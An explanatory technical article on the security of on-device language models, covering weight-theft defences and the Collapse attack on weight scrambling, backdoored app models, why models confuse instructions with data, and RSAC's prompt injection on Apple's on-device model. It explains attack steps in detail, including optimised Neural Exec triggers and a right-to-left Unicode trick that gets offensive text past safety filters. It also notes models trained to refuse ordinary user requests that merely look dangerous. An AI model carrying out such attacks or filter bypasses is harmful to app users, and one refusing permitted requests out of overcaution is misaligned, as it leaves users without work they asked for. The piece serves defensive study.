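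TZ-LLM doesn't defend against side channels or physical attacks on the memory chips, whose contents TrustZone doesn't encrypt. It also relies on the secure operating system having no serious flaws. Physical attacks matter because the person trying to steal the weights may be the phone's owner, who has physical access to the chips.

### Scrambling the weights

Another approach does only a small part of the work in the secure world and sends the heavy arithmetic outside with scrambled weights. Most of a language model's work is multiplying a list of numbers X by a table of weights W. The secure world gives the outside chip a scrambled table W̃, the chip returns XW̃, and the secure world undoes the scrambling to get XW.

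For example, suppose X is (2, 3) and W has the columns (1, 2) and (4, 5). The correct answers are 2×1 + 3×2 = 8 and 2×4 + 3×5 = 23. The secure part multiplies the first column by 10 and the second by 3, then swaps them, so the chip receives (12, 15) and (10, 20) and returns 69 and 80. The secure part swaps the results back and divides by 10 and 3, which gives 8 and 23.

Adding a random number to every weight would hide the weights much better. But the secure part would then have to multiply X by the whole table of random numbers to correct the answer, which takes as much computation as the original multiplication. Practical schemes therefore use scrambling that takes little computation to undo, but it leaves patterns an attacker can find.

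Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the weight scrambling in seven published schemes uses only four operations. They proved that any efficient combination of these operations can take the form:

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes a small fraction of the weights, and L adds a "low-rank" table, which is built from only a few columns of numbers. D multiplies each column of the weights by its own factor, and Π shuffles the columns. The proof works by merging steps, since repeating an operation doesn't create a new kind of protection. Two shuffles in a row, for instance, amount to one shuffle. The proof doesn't show whether the general form is safe, so the researchers built an attack on it called Collapse.

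Collapse exploits the directions of the columns. In the example above, the scrambled column (10, 20) still has its numbers in the same 1:2 ratio as the original (1, 2). S changes too few numbers to tilt a column much, and L affects only a few of the hundreds of directions in which a column can point. Collapse works as follows:

1. The attacker records several scrambled versions of the same weights, which become available because many schemes change their scrambling regularly.
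2. The attacker places groups of columns from two versions side by side and counts their independent directions. The more columns the groups share, the lower the count, and repeated tests show which columns match.
3. Four matched versions reveal the pattern that L added to each, and the attacker subtracts it.
4. The attacker compares the resulting columns with those of the public model from which the company started, and uses the closest matches to restore their order and approximate size.
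5. The attacker trains the result briefly on at most 1% as much data as the company used, which repairs much of the remaining damage.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on the scrambling used in five published schemes, and on the general form, using four models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The copies averaged 90–91% accuracy on tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. An attacker with the real weights got 91.1%, and one who trained the public model on the same small amount of data, without using the scrambled weights, got 62.5%.

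Changing the scrambling more often can make the theft easier, because each change gives the attacker another version to compare. But Collapse also requires the protected model to be a modified version of a public one, so the attacker has nothing to match the columns against if a company trains its own model from scratch and keeps it private. The tests measured accuracy at classifying text and images, so they don't show how well a stolen copy would write an email or choose a tool.

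The researchers then proposed a stronger scheme that mixes columns together and rows together. Collapse averaged only 62.2% against this scheme, so the scrambled weights gave the attacker no measurable advantage on average. However, the researchers did not adapt the attack to the new scheme, and they do not claim that the scheme would withstand an attack designed for it.

Its overhead is still high, about the same as that of earlier schemes. In the prototype, one block of BERT-Base, a small language model with 12 such blocks, took about 900 milliseconds. Arithmetic on the graphics chip took less than 5 milliseconds, and scrambling, unscrambling and moving data took nearly all the rest. The prototype ran partly in Python, so a phone maker could probably speed it up. Models on phones also need to be small, and Wang and colleagues point out that many scrambling schemes don't work with quantisation.

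### Replaced and backdoored models

Someone who can write to the model file can change how the model behaves. A crude change would break the model, and the user would notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model works normally until its input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored email assistant might summarise thousands of messages correctly but label as safe any message that contains a certain phrase, or request a particular tool when it reads that phrase.

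*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes a method for extracting models from real apps, converting them into an editable form and adding backdoors with hidden triggers. An earlier method, DeepPayload, also planted backdoors in real models but was easier to detect. The watermarks that Huang and colleagues added to 327 apps were harmless backdoors, so their results show how many apps someone could alter and rebuild. All of this work involved conventional deep-learning models. A backdoor in a phone's language model could do more damage if the model can act on the user's data.

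To harm other people, the attacker must get the altered model onto their phones, for example by offering a rebuilt app on an unofficial store. Digital signatures make this harder. The provider computes a short fingerprint of the file (a hash) and signs it with a private key that it keeps secret. The phone computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and the attacker can't sign the new hash without the private key.

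Android apps carry a signature that covers the files inside them, including any model. Android won't install a rebuilt app as an update to the original, because the signatures don't match, but a user can still be tricked into installing it as a new app. As Sun and colleagues note, some apps download their models after installation. The app's signature doesn't cover those files, so the app has to check them itself.

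A signature shows who approved a file, but doesn't show that the file is safe. If a developer starts from a public model that already contains a backdoor, the finished app will contain the backdoor and still have a valid signature. An old version with a known weakness also keeps its valid signature, so the phone must block downgrades to it.

### Protection for the provider and for the user

Most of these protections serve the company that owns the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on attacks and defences for on-device models. Half of the defences addressed model theft. About a third of the attack papers concerned inputs designed to fool the model, but none of the defence papers it reviewed addressed such inputs.

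| Protection | For the provider | For the user |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the stored file | stops simple copying, but not a search of the memory | very little |
| Running the model in the secure world | hides the weights from a compromised operating system | hides the model's working data, but not the messages that apps send it or the replies they receive |
| Scrambling the weights | makes copying harder, though Collapse defeated the older schemes tested | very little, since the outside chip still handles data derived from the user's text |
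| Watermarking | helps prove theft afterwards | none |
| Signing the file | stops others from passing off an altered model as the provider's | keeps altered models off the phone if the software checks the signature |

Hiding the weights could help users indirectly, because attackers would lose access to the gradients that make their search for adversarial inputs efficient. But an attacker can still buy a phone, send the hidden model one input after another and study the replies, without the monitoring that a cloud provider can do.

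## Why a language model does not separate instructions from data

Protecting a model's weights does not control how the model responds to the text it reads. Suppose an app sends a model the instruction "Summarise the message below in one sentence." The message comes from a football coach: "Practice has moved to Thursday at six. Reply YES to confirm." A good summary would mention the new time and the coach's request for a reply, but the model might just answer "YES". If it can send messages, it might confirm before the user has decided whether to go.

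A language model can mistake data for instructions even when no attacker is involved. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up Microsoft's Phi-3-medium as an email client, told it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked it for a summary. One email asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model made a tool call to send it.

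### One sequence of tokens

Before the model computes anything, ordinary software joins the developer's instruction and the coach's message. It also inserts role markers, special tokens that show where the text from each source begins. If every word, full stop and marker took one token, the context would be 24 tokens long:

| Tokens | Contents | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a marker that opens the developer's text | the app's software |
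| 2–9 | Summarise the message below in one sentence. | the developer |
| 10 | a marker that opens the material to summarise | the app's software |
| 11–23 | Practice has moved to Thursday at six. Reply YES to confirm. | the coach |
| 24 | a marker that opens the model's reply | the app's software |

The model receives only the numbers that stand for these tokens, in order. The right-hand column is not part of its input. Its reply begins with token 25, whose probability depends on everything before it:

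P(t₂₅ | t₁, t₂, …, t₂₄)

Each token's number selects a row of the embedding table, and "Reply" selects the same row whether the developer or the coach wrote it. The model's layers then combine the numbers for each token with those for earlier tokens. Nothing in this arithmetic prevents the coach's last sentence from changing the model's task.

Blocking the coach's words wouldn't work either, because the app needs them to determine what the summary contains. They shouldn't determine whether the model writes a summary at all, but both depend on the same next-token probabilities. The model might give "Practice" a 90% chance of being the first word of the reply and "YES" a 4% chance. If the coach adds that he needs an answer tonight, those probabilities may change, and the developer has no setting that fixes them.

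### What role markers and training add

Early language models had no role markers. A model asked what 1 + 1 is might respond by asking what 2 + 2 is, because it was only continuing the text (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). People got better answers by typing labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" into the prompt. Developers later replaced these labels with special tokens that software inserts, and added other tokens for tool results and for the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

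Role markers give the model useful information. In the example, token 10 shows where the message starts, and the coach shouldn't be able to produce that token by typing (a later section covers forged markers). But the marker is still one of 24 tokens, and its effect on the reply depends entirely on what the model learned in training.

For this training, a company collects contexts with good replies and adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. If many of the examples include a document containing a request that the good reply doesn't act on, the model becomes less likely to act on such requests. OpenAI publishes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which gives every instruction a level of authority. Instructions with more authority override those with less. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (thezvi), the first version put tool results at the bottom,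 below the user. By default, the model had to treat any instructions in tool results, attachments or quoted text as information. Under that rule, it should report the coach's request without acting on it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target that the company's models don't yet fully meet. Training can't cover every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. For example, it might learn to ignore requests because they resemble attacks in its training examples, rather than because they come from a document. Tests that use familiar attacks wouldn't reveal the difference.

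Training can't turn this tendency into a fixed boundary. In its last step, the model computes the scores for the next token as z = W h, as in the attack on leftover memory. Training sets W and the other weights, but h sums up the whole context, including the coach's sentence. Training can make "YES" an unlikely answer to messages like those in the examples, but other wording produces a different h and therefore different scores, so an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

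### The name and the comparison with databases

Researchers discovered the weakness in 2022 in GPT-3, an OpenAI model that many companies were building into their products. The company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Jon Cefalu with that report and Riley Goodside with making the problem public in September. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an order to write something else. GPT-3 followed the order, and did so again when he added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it.

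The next day, 12 September, Simon Willison, who also describes the "lethal trifecta", proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). In November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), an early academic study, found that simple handwritten inputs could easily divert GPT-3 from its task.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a messaging app looks up all the messages from one sender. A carelessly written app pastes the sender's name into the text of the query. An attacker can choose a name that contains a quotation mark followed by a command. The database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest as part of the query.

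Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, such as:

`select body from messages where sender = ?`

1. The app sends the database this query, with a question mark in place of the name.
2. The database works out what the query does: compare each message's sender with a value and return the text of the messages that match.
3. The app supplies the name separately.
4. The database compares the name with each sender. If the name contains a command, the database simply searches for a sender with that odd name and finds none.

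The database fixes the operation before the name arrives, so no name can change it. A language model has no equivalent of the second step. It interprets the instruction to summarise and the message in the same calculation, rather than fixing the operation first and then applying it to the message. The database can also compare names without interpreting them, whereas a model can't summarise the coach's message well without interpreting "Reply YES to confirm" as a request.

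Willison wanted a similar arrangement for GPT-3, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had separate inputs but was still vulnerable to instructions in the data. Separate inputs don't help if the model can still follow instructions from either. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the existing design of language models.

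### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. Their separation score compares the model's replies when the same request appears in each place:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here g is the model, which takes instructions as its first input and data as its second. It gives a probability for every possible reply. The task is s, the data is d, and x is an extra request called a probe. The probe appears in the data in the first case and in the instructions in the second. D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and E averages this difference over many tasks, data texts and probes.

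Suppose s is "Summarise the message below in one sentence", d is the news about Thursday and x is "Reply YES to confirm". If the software joined its two inputs without markers, both cases would produce the same text, with s first, then x, then d. The replies would have the same probabilities, so the score would be zero.

Nobody can compare the probabilities of all possible replies, so in practice the researchers look for a revealing word, which they call a witness. "Reply YES" would make a poor probe, because a good summary of the coach's message might also contain "YES". One of their own probes asks for the name for a group of crows, in a text whose tone the model is supposed to judge. A reply that contains "murder" almost certainly answers the question, since the word has no place in a judgement about tone. The practical scores are:

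separation = probes answered as instructions but not as data ÷ probes answered as instructions

utility = probes answered as instructions ÷ all probes

For example, a model might answer 8 of 10 probes when they appear among the instructions, so its utility is 80%. If it also answers 6 of those 8 when they appear in the data, it has separated only 2 of the 8, and its separation score is 25%.

The researchers ran 9,160 such tests on nine models. They also tried to improve the scores, for instance by writing prompts that explained which part was data and by training the models further on examples. These are the results for five of the models:

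| Model | Without extra measures: separation / utility | With the best prompt tried | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | not tested |
| Llama-3 (8 billion weights) | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 44.3% / 83.3% | 62.6% / 59.7% | 93.3% / 16.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% / 84.8% | 30.8% / 86.2% | 97.0% / 69.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% / 36.7% | 92.4% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 30.1% |

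Further training produced high separation scores but often made the models less useful. After this training, Llama-2 answered only 16.5% of the probes even when they were genuine instructions, so it seems to have learned to ignore most such requests wherever they appeared. With a good prompt, GPT-4 did well on both separation and usefulness, but it still answered hundreds of probes placed in the data. It also helped create the tests, which may have given it an advantage.

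Gemma-2B, the closest of these to the models on phones, had the best separation score without extra measures, perhaps partly because it was a weak model. Zverev and colleagues suspect that smaller models struggle to do two tasks at once and so skip the probe when they already have another task. Within each model family, more capable models tended to have lower separation scores, and the researchers doubted that larger models and more training data would solve the problem.

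The scores without extra measures probably understate how well the models separated instructions from data. The researchers put the task in the developer's part of the context and the data in the user's part, but training teaches models to answer users' questions. The prompts that identified the data removed much of this ambiguity, but even with them, the seven models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged only 52.6% separation.

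The score also doesn't show whether a model handled the probe correctly as data. *DRIP* (Liu, Lin and Dong, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to translate a paragraph into French. If the paragraph includes a request for the name of France's capital, the model should translate that request. A model that left it out would still get a perfect score for separation, because its reply wouldn't contain "Paris".

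All nine models are now old, and newer ones resist simple attacks better. Ye and colleagues asked OpenAI models to summarise web pages that contained hidden commands to steal a file. Ordinary commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts, except against gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26%. But when the researchers also imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) found a similar gap with ChatGPT 5.3. One known kind of attack diverted the model from summarising a page in 4 of 136 attempts, while a new kind did so in 121 of 168. A test with familiar wording can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

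### How a model infers who is speaking

If wording matters this much, a model may be judging the source of a text by how it sounds instead of by the markers around it. To look for this inside the models, Ye and colleagues placed the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five kinds of role marker: system instructions (which set the model's overall behaviour), the user's text, the model's reasoning, its reply and tool results. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the markers from the model's internal numbers for each token. Because the wording was the same every time, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

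The researchers then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and put them inside the markers for tool results, as if the text had come from a web page. In four models, the classifier still gave "user" an average probability of between 76% and 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%, so the markers did not determine how it classified the text. In a conversation about gardening, the classifier also recognised the model's own reasoning as reasoning when the researchers removed the markers, and when they put the whole conversation inside user markers. A user might phrase a request to an assistant as "Reply YES to confirm", so that text may register as a user's request even when the markers are correct.

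These internal readings also helped predict the models' behavior. In 1,000 attempts, the researchers hid the same command in web pages and varied only the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier's reading for "user" was in the lowest group, and 70% of the time when it was in the highest. Stating that the command came from the user could raise the reading, and anyone who can write a web page can include such a statement.

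That result is a correlation, and text that makes a command sound like the user's may also make it more persuasive in other ways. Another experiment gives stronger evidence that style itself matters. Researchers took attacks that imitated a model's reasoning and had another model reword them, keeping the argument but removing the imitated style. The attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

A command that sounds like the user may still fail. Ordinary injected commands failed most of the time even against gpt-oss-20b, one of the four models whose internal numbers the researchers examined. Ye and colleagues attribute such failures to training on familiar attacks. That would explain why new kinds of attack work much better, but they infer it from the pattern of results and don't examine the training. The four models had between 20 billion and 120 billion weights, so the study doesn't show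 how the smaller models on most phones represent role markers.

### The confused-deputy argument

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers against taking the comparison with SQL injection too far. The warning came from its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The argument runs as follows:

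1. SQL injection has a cure because databases handle instructions and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference.
2. A language model has no built-in distinction between the two. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.
3. Detecting attacks, marking data and training models to give priority to instructions all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. They can reduce the risk, but can't remove it.
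4. A model with access to tools can therefore become a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less power tricks into using its power for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy".
5. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete cure. Developers should limit what a confused model can do and, if they can't accept the remaining risk, consider not using a language model at all.

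In the coach example, the phone assistant is the "deputy" because it can send messages from the user's account and the coach can't. If the coach's message causes the assistant to send a confirmation, the coach has in effect used the account without having access to it.

The third step is the weakest part of the argument because a model can learn a distinction that nobody built into it. No programmer gives a language model the rules of English grammar, yet it rarely makes grammatical mistakes. It might learn to tell instructions from data just as well. But an attacker can gain a great deal from finding the rare prompt that makes a model send private data, whereas hardly anyone gains from finding one that makes it write bad grammar. Ye and colleagues cite research in which human attackers routinely reached a 100% success rate against models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests. This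 doesn't prove that a complete fix is impossible, and David C claims only that there may never be one. But it is a good reason for phone makers not to rely on the model alone to protect a user's messages.

The second step describes current models, but a different design could mark where each token came from. Zverev and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the solution might require a new architecture. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried one that changes the embedding of every token in the data, so that "Reply" starts with different numbers in the coach's message than in the developer's instruction. This raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over standard models with the same training. It also made injections less successful, though many still worked.

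The new design weakens the claim that a language model can't represent the difference between instructions and data. Unlike a database running a parameterised query, however, the model still has to learn what to do with the altered embeddings, so the design doesn't guarantee that the model will respect that difference every time.

### When the user wants the message obeyed

Suppose the user tells the phone assistant, "Do what this message asks." The assistant should now send "YES" to the coach. The coach's message has not changed, but the user has turned it from something to summarise into something to follow. ASIDE assumes that an email client should always treat emails as data. An assistant that strictly followed that rule would have to refuse the user's request.

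Suppose the coach also asks in the message for the phone numbers of everyone in the user's contacts. The user's request, taken literally, covers this too, but the user may not have read that far. Even a perfect record of who wrote each word wouldn't distinguish the two requests, because the coach wrote both. The assistant needs information about what the user has authorised the coach to ask for.

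Under OpenAI's levels of authority, the coach's message has no authority of its own, so any authority it has must come from the user. How much the user meant to give is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's guidance on side effects recommends actions that are reversible, proportionate to the task and unlikely to cause unpleasant surprises. That would probably allow replying "YES", which the user can correct with another message, but would count against sending a list of contacts. However, the model makes this judgement after reading the coach's message, which may influence the judgement.

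David C also mentions a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The coach can't send messages from the user's account, so under this rule an assistant that has read his message couldn't send them either. The rule would protect the contacts but also block the harmless "YES", unless the user could approve the reply in a way that didn't depend on the model.

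Copying and pasting creates the opposite problem. If the user pastes the coach's message into a request, the whole request appears inside the user's markers, although the coach wrote part of it. The first Model Spec partly dealt with this by treating quoted text as untrusted wherever it appeared. But people often paste text without quotation marks, and the model has to work out from the wording which part the coach wrote.

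Ye and colleagues point out that if a model can't distinguish the user's requests from other people's, training it to treat every request that looks dangerous as suspect would make it apply the same treatment to the user's requests. It might refuse to send a contact list even when the user wanted to share it, and the model's assessment of the request would override the user's wishes.

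## An attack on Apple's on-device model

In April 2026, researchers at RSAC, which runs the RSAC security conference, published an attack on the small language model built into Apple's operating systems. The attacker is a stranger who can write part of a document that an app passes to the model. The attacker wants the app to display something Apple would normally block, such as an insult or a phishing message.

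The attacker therefore has to make the model follow the instruction in the document instead of doing the app's task, and also get the forbidden text past Apple's filters.

### The filters around the model

Apple has published few details of how it screens requests to the model, so RSAC inferred the process from its own research. When an app sends a prompt, an input filter checks it first. If the filter finds unsafe content, the request fails and the model never runs. Otherwise the model either writes a reply or refuses because of its safety training. An output filter then checks any reply, and if it finds unsafe content, the app receives only an error. RSAC found no way to reach the model without going through both filters. 9to5Mac's *Researchers detail how a prompt injection attack bypassed Apple Intelligence protections* notes that the attack worked even though the researchers weren't certain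 they had the process right.

If it is right, the filters check for offensive or dangerous content, not for instructions written by a stranger. A request to add a phone number to the user's contacts contains nothing offensive, so it would not trigger a filter of this kind. An attacker has to get past the filters only when the wording of the request would trigger them.

### Searching for a trigger

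To take over the model, RSAC used a method that one of its researchers, Dario Pasquini, had developed earlier with two colleagues. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) divides an injection into two parts. The payload is the instruction that the attacker wants the model to follow. The execution trigger is the surrounding text that makes the model treat the payload as an instruction. People usually write triggers by hand, for example by telling the model to ignore everything before. Neural Exec finds them by a process similar to training, but it changes the trigger text instead of the model's weights.

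In the main experiments, a trigger had 15 tokens before the payload and 5 after it. The search looks for the trigger T that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ P( y(a) | p(g ← T(a)) ) ]

Here a is the payload, and T(a) is the payload with the trigger around it. The arrow means that the attacker places T(a) inside ordinary text, g, and p is the app's complete prompt containing that text. The target, y(a), is the reply the model would give if asked directly to do a. P is the probability of that reply, and E averages it over many payloads, prompts and texts.

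Suppose the payload is "Name five famous paintings". Asked directly, the model would list five paintings. If an app asks the model to summarise an article about railways with the same words in the middle, the model is very unlikely to reply with that list. The search looks for 20 tokens that make that reply likely. Because the target is the model's own answer, the attacker doesn't have to write a separate answer for every payload.

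The search works as follows:

1. The software starts with 20 random tokens, or with a handwritten trigger.
2. It picks a batch of payloads, prompts and ordinary texts, puts the trigger around each payload and inserts the result at a random point in a text.
3. It computes a gradient, which estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would help at each of the 20 positions.
4. It tries a random selection of the most promising replacements and keeps the trigger that scores best on the batch.
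5. It repeats these steps until the score on a separate set of 100 prompts and payloads stops improving, usually after 150 to 250 rounds.

The fourth step is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing one token with another is a much larger change. The software therefore has to run the model on each candidate to find out whether the replacement helps.

The score also gives more weight to the start of the reply, multiplying the result for token j of an n-token reply by (n − j)². In a 100-token reply, the first token counts almost four times as much as the fiftieth. During the search, the software supplies the correct earlier tokens when it scores each later one. In a real attack, the model has to produce those tokens itself, and if it starts summarising the railway article, it will probably continue.

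### Why one trigger fits many instructions

The averaging explains why an attacker can use the same trigger with different payloads. Pasquini and colleagues drew payloads from a set of about 50,000 instructions and could assemble about a million different prompts, for tasks such as translating text and documenting code. A trigger that worked only for the question about paintings would get a poor average score, so the search favours text that changes how the model treats whatever is between the trigger's two parts. RSAC could therefore replace the payload without searching again.

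The random placement has a similar effect for the surrounding text, since a trigger that worked only at the start of a document would also score badly. Pasquini and colleagues also ruled out line breaks, because apps that search long documents often split them at line breaks, which could separate the trigger from its payload. In a simulated search system with 500-character pieces, a common default, an average of 80% of the injections reached the model's context intact.

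The finished triggers look like gibberish, but some patterns recur. Many contain fragments of computer code that close one passage and open another. Others contain near-copies of the markers that show a model where instructions begin, although Pasquini and colleagues had barred the search from using the real ones. This fits the evidence from Ye and colleagues that models infer a text's source partly from how it is written. Removing the real markers from untrusted text therefore doesn't remove everything that works like a marker.

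The triggers succeeded in 91% of tests on average across four public models with 7 billion to 47 billion parameters. On each model, they were at least twice as effective as the best of 12 handwritten triggers. Another language model judged the results and counted a reply as a success even if the attacked model also completed the app's original task.

### How RSAC obtained a trigger for Apple's model

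Searching for a trigger requires gradients, and therefore the model's weights, which RSAC believes users and apps can't read. RSAC doesn't disclose how it optimised its trigger for Apple's model. AppleInsider reports that attackers need only the ability to send inputs through Apple's normal interface. That is enough to use a finished trigger, but it doesn't explain how anyone would find one.

RSAC might have optimised the trigger on a public model and then tried it on Apple's. Pasquini and colleagues found that triggers made this way often transfer poorly. One that worked very well on its own target did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of three other public models. Triggers transferred considerably better when the search started from a handwritten one. RSAC might also have used a search that needs only the model's outputs, a method Pasquini and colleagues left for future work.

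Apple itself may have provided a third route. Its *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit that let developers teach the on-device model a specialised skill by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that takes up about 160 megabytes. The toolkit came with files for the base model, which developers could run on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory or on a Linux machine. Training an adapter involves computing gradients through the base model, even though the base weights don't change. Someone with those files could therefore probably have searched for triggers too.

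RSAC doesn't mention the toolkit, so this shows only that a route may have existed. Anyone who joined Apple's developer programme and accepted its terms could download the toolkit. Apple has since stopped updating it, and the last version doesn't work with iOS 27.

### Hiding words from the filters

The second part of the attack uses Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems. Unicode includes invisible characters that control how text appears. One of them, the right-to-left override, displays the characters after it from right to left, which helps when a document mixes English with Arabic or Hebrew. After this character, the letters "olleh" appear on the screen as "hello".

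RSAC's payload told the model to write the control character followed by an offensive sentence spelled backwards. Each stage of the process then handled the text differently:

| Stage | What it receives | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| App | a document containing the injection | the app adds the document to its own instruction |
| Input filter | the trigger and the reversed sentence | it finds nothing to block |
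| Model | the same text | it drops the app's task and writes the reversed sentence |
| Output filter | the control character and the reversed sentence | it finds nothing to block |
| Screen | the same characters | it displays the sentence the right way round |

The trick is old, and the researchers were surprised that it worked. They report that it also often got past the model's own safety training. But it works only when the reply is displayed on a screen, because a program that reads the reply receives the letters in reverse. An app could also defeat it by removing the control character before displaying the text.

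### What the 76% measures

RSAC tested the attack with prompts built from three pools of text. The first contained tasks that an app might set, such as changing a text to American spelling. The second contained offensive or harmful sentences written by the researchers, and the third contained paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles. For each prompt, the researchers picked one item at random from each pool and combined them with the trigger and the reversed sentence. They sent 100 of these prompts to Apple's model through the operating system, and the attack succeeded on 76.

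An attack counted as successful if the unwanted sentence appeared on the screen. The test didn't involve stealing or sending messages. RSAC's own researchers ran it, and Apple reviewed their account before publication, but a review is not an independent replication. RSAC reports only the combined result for the two techniques, so it isn't clear how often the trigger would have worked alone.

A hundred attempts is enough for a rough estimate, but a smaller number can be misleading. In *RIPA* (2026), a study of injections against robots controlled by language models, every model seemed to fail either always or never after five attempts with each attack. After 100, one attack had a success rate of 61%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 71%. A similar calculation for RSAC's result gives an interval from about 67% to 83%. That range allows for chance in picking items from the pools, but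 does not show how well the attack would work with other triggers, longer documents or apps with their own defences.

An earlier outside test, *A First Look* by the security company CyCraft, was much more favourable. It found that Apple's on-device model performed strongly on safety in both static and adversarial tests, with some possible weaknesses when requests used technical language. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because CyCraft examined the model's safety behaviour more generally, while RSAC combined two techniques to defeat particular protections.

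### From unwanted text to unwanted actions

A companion post, RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, suggests that an attacker might use the same techniques to reach fitness records in the app SmartGym or family videos in the editing app VLLO. The published test doesn't show this. The model can reach such data only if the app supplies it or gives the model a tool for fetching it, and the attacker would also need some way to get the data off the phone.

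There is slightly more evidence that the attack could create a new contact. Petros Efstathopoulos, RSAC's head of research and development, told The Register that the team had verified this (*Security researchers tricked Apple Intelligence into cursing at users*, 2026). An attacker could save their own number under a name such as "mom", and later messages from that number would appear to come from the user's mother. This is more serious than an insult on the screen, but RSAC gives no success rate for it, and the 76% doesn't apply.

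### How many people were at risk

RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people were using apps open to the attack. It counted the App Store reviews of apps that Apple had highlighted by September 2025 for using the on-device model. It then assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write a review, so an app with 1,000 reviews would have between 20,000 and 200,000 customers. It also estimated how many of the downloads were recent enough to include the AI features. The assumption about reviews alone produces a tenfold range, as wide as the one between RSAC's two figures.

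SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* and AppleInsider both report the estimate as a number of users. The Register reports up to 1 million apps, apparently mistaking users for apps. It also says the attack put millions of users at risk, which is more than RSAC claimed. RSAC's figure of at least 200 million devices covers all devices capable of running Apple Intelligence, whether or not they had a vulnerable app.

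Even the correct figure could be too low or too high. It leaves out apps that Apple hadn't highlighted and apps released between September and the fix. But it may include people who had stopped using an app, and apps that rarely pass the model text a stranger could have written. RSAC had seen no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real victims.

### Whether small models are easier to inject

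The Register reports that Apple's on-device model is easier to attack than a large cloud model because it is smaller. heise's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* also attributes the main problems to the weaker local models. RSAC's published results can't settle this because they don't include the same attack on a larger model.

Some other tests do suggest that very small models are more vulnerable. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested ten models with 94 prompts from sources such as Reddit and research papers. The four models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters failed on 31% to 71% of the prompts. The six with 3 billion to 7 billion parameters didn't fail on any.

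Apple's model, with about 3 billion parameters, would be on the safe side of that line, but RSAC's attack still worked most of the time. Neural Exec was also highly effective against a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, which made one of the six models with a perfect score. A perfect score on 94 known prompts therefore doesn't show that a model would resist a trigger optimised against it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found a smaller difference when it gave 13 models web pages containing injections. Small models followed the injections 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for large models and 0.6% for both medium-sized models and closed models, whose weights are not public. Small models identified 4.8% of the attacks, while closed models identified 25.1%. The page's format mattered more than model size alone. Across all 13 models, injections worked 3.9% of the time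 in plain text and 1.1% in HTML, the code behind a web page. Small models often failed to produce a usable answer to long pages, which made them look safer than they were.

Older tests found the opposite pattern. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports experiments from 2022 in which injections diverted the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) 24.28% of the time, but GPT-2 (1.5 billion) only 7.85% of the time. The proposed explanation is that an injected instruction can divert a model only if the model is capable enough to follow it. A model that can only translate, for example, will translate the injection instead of following it. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) likewise found that the models that did their assigned tasks best also followed more injections.

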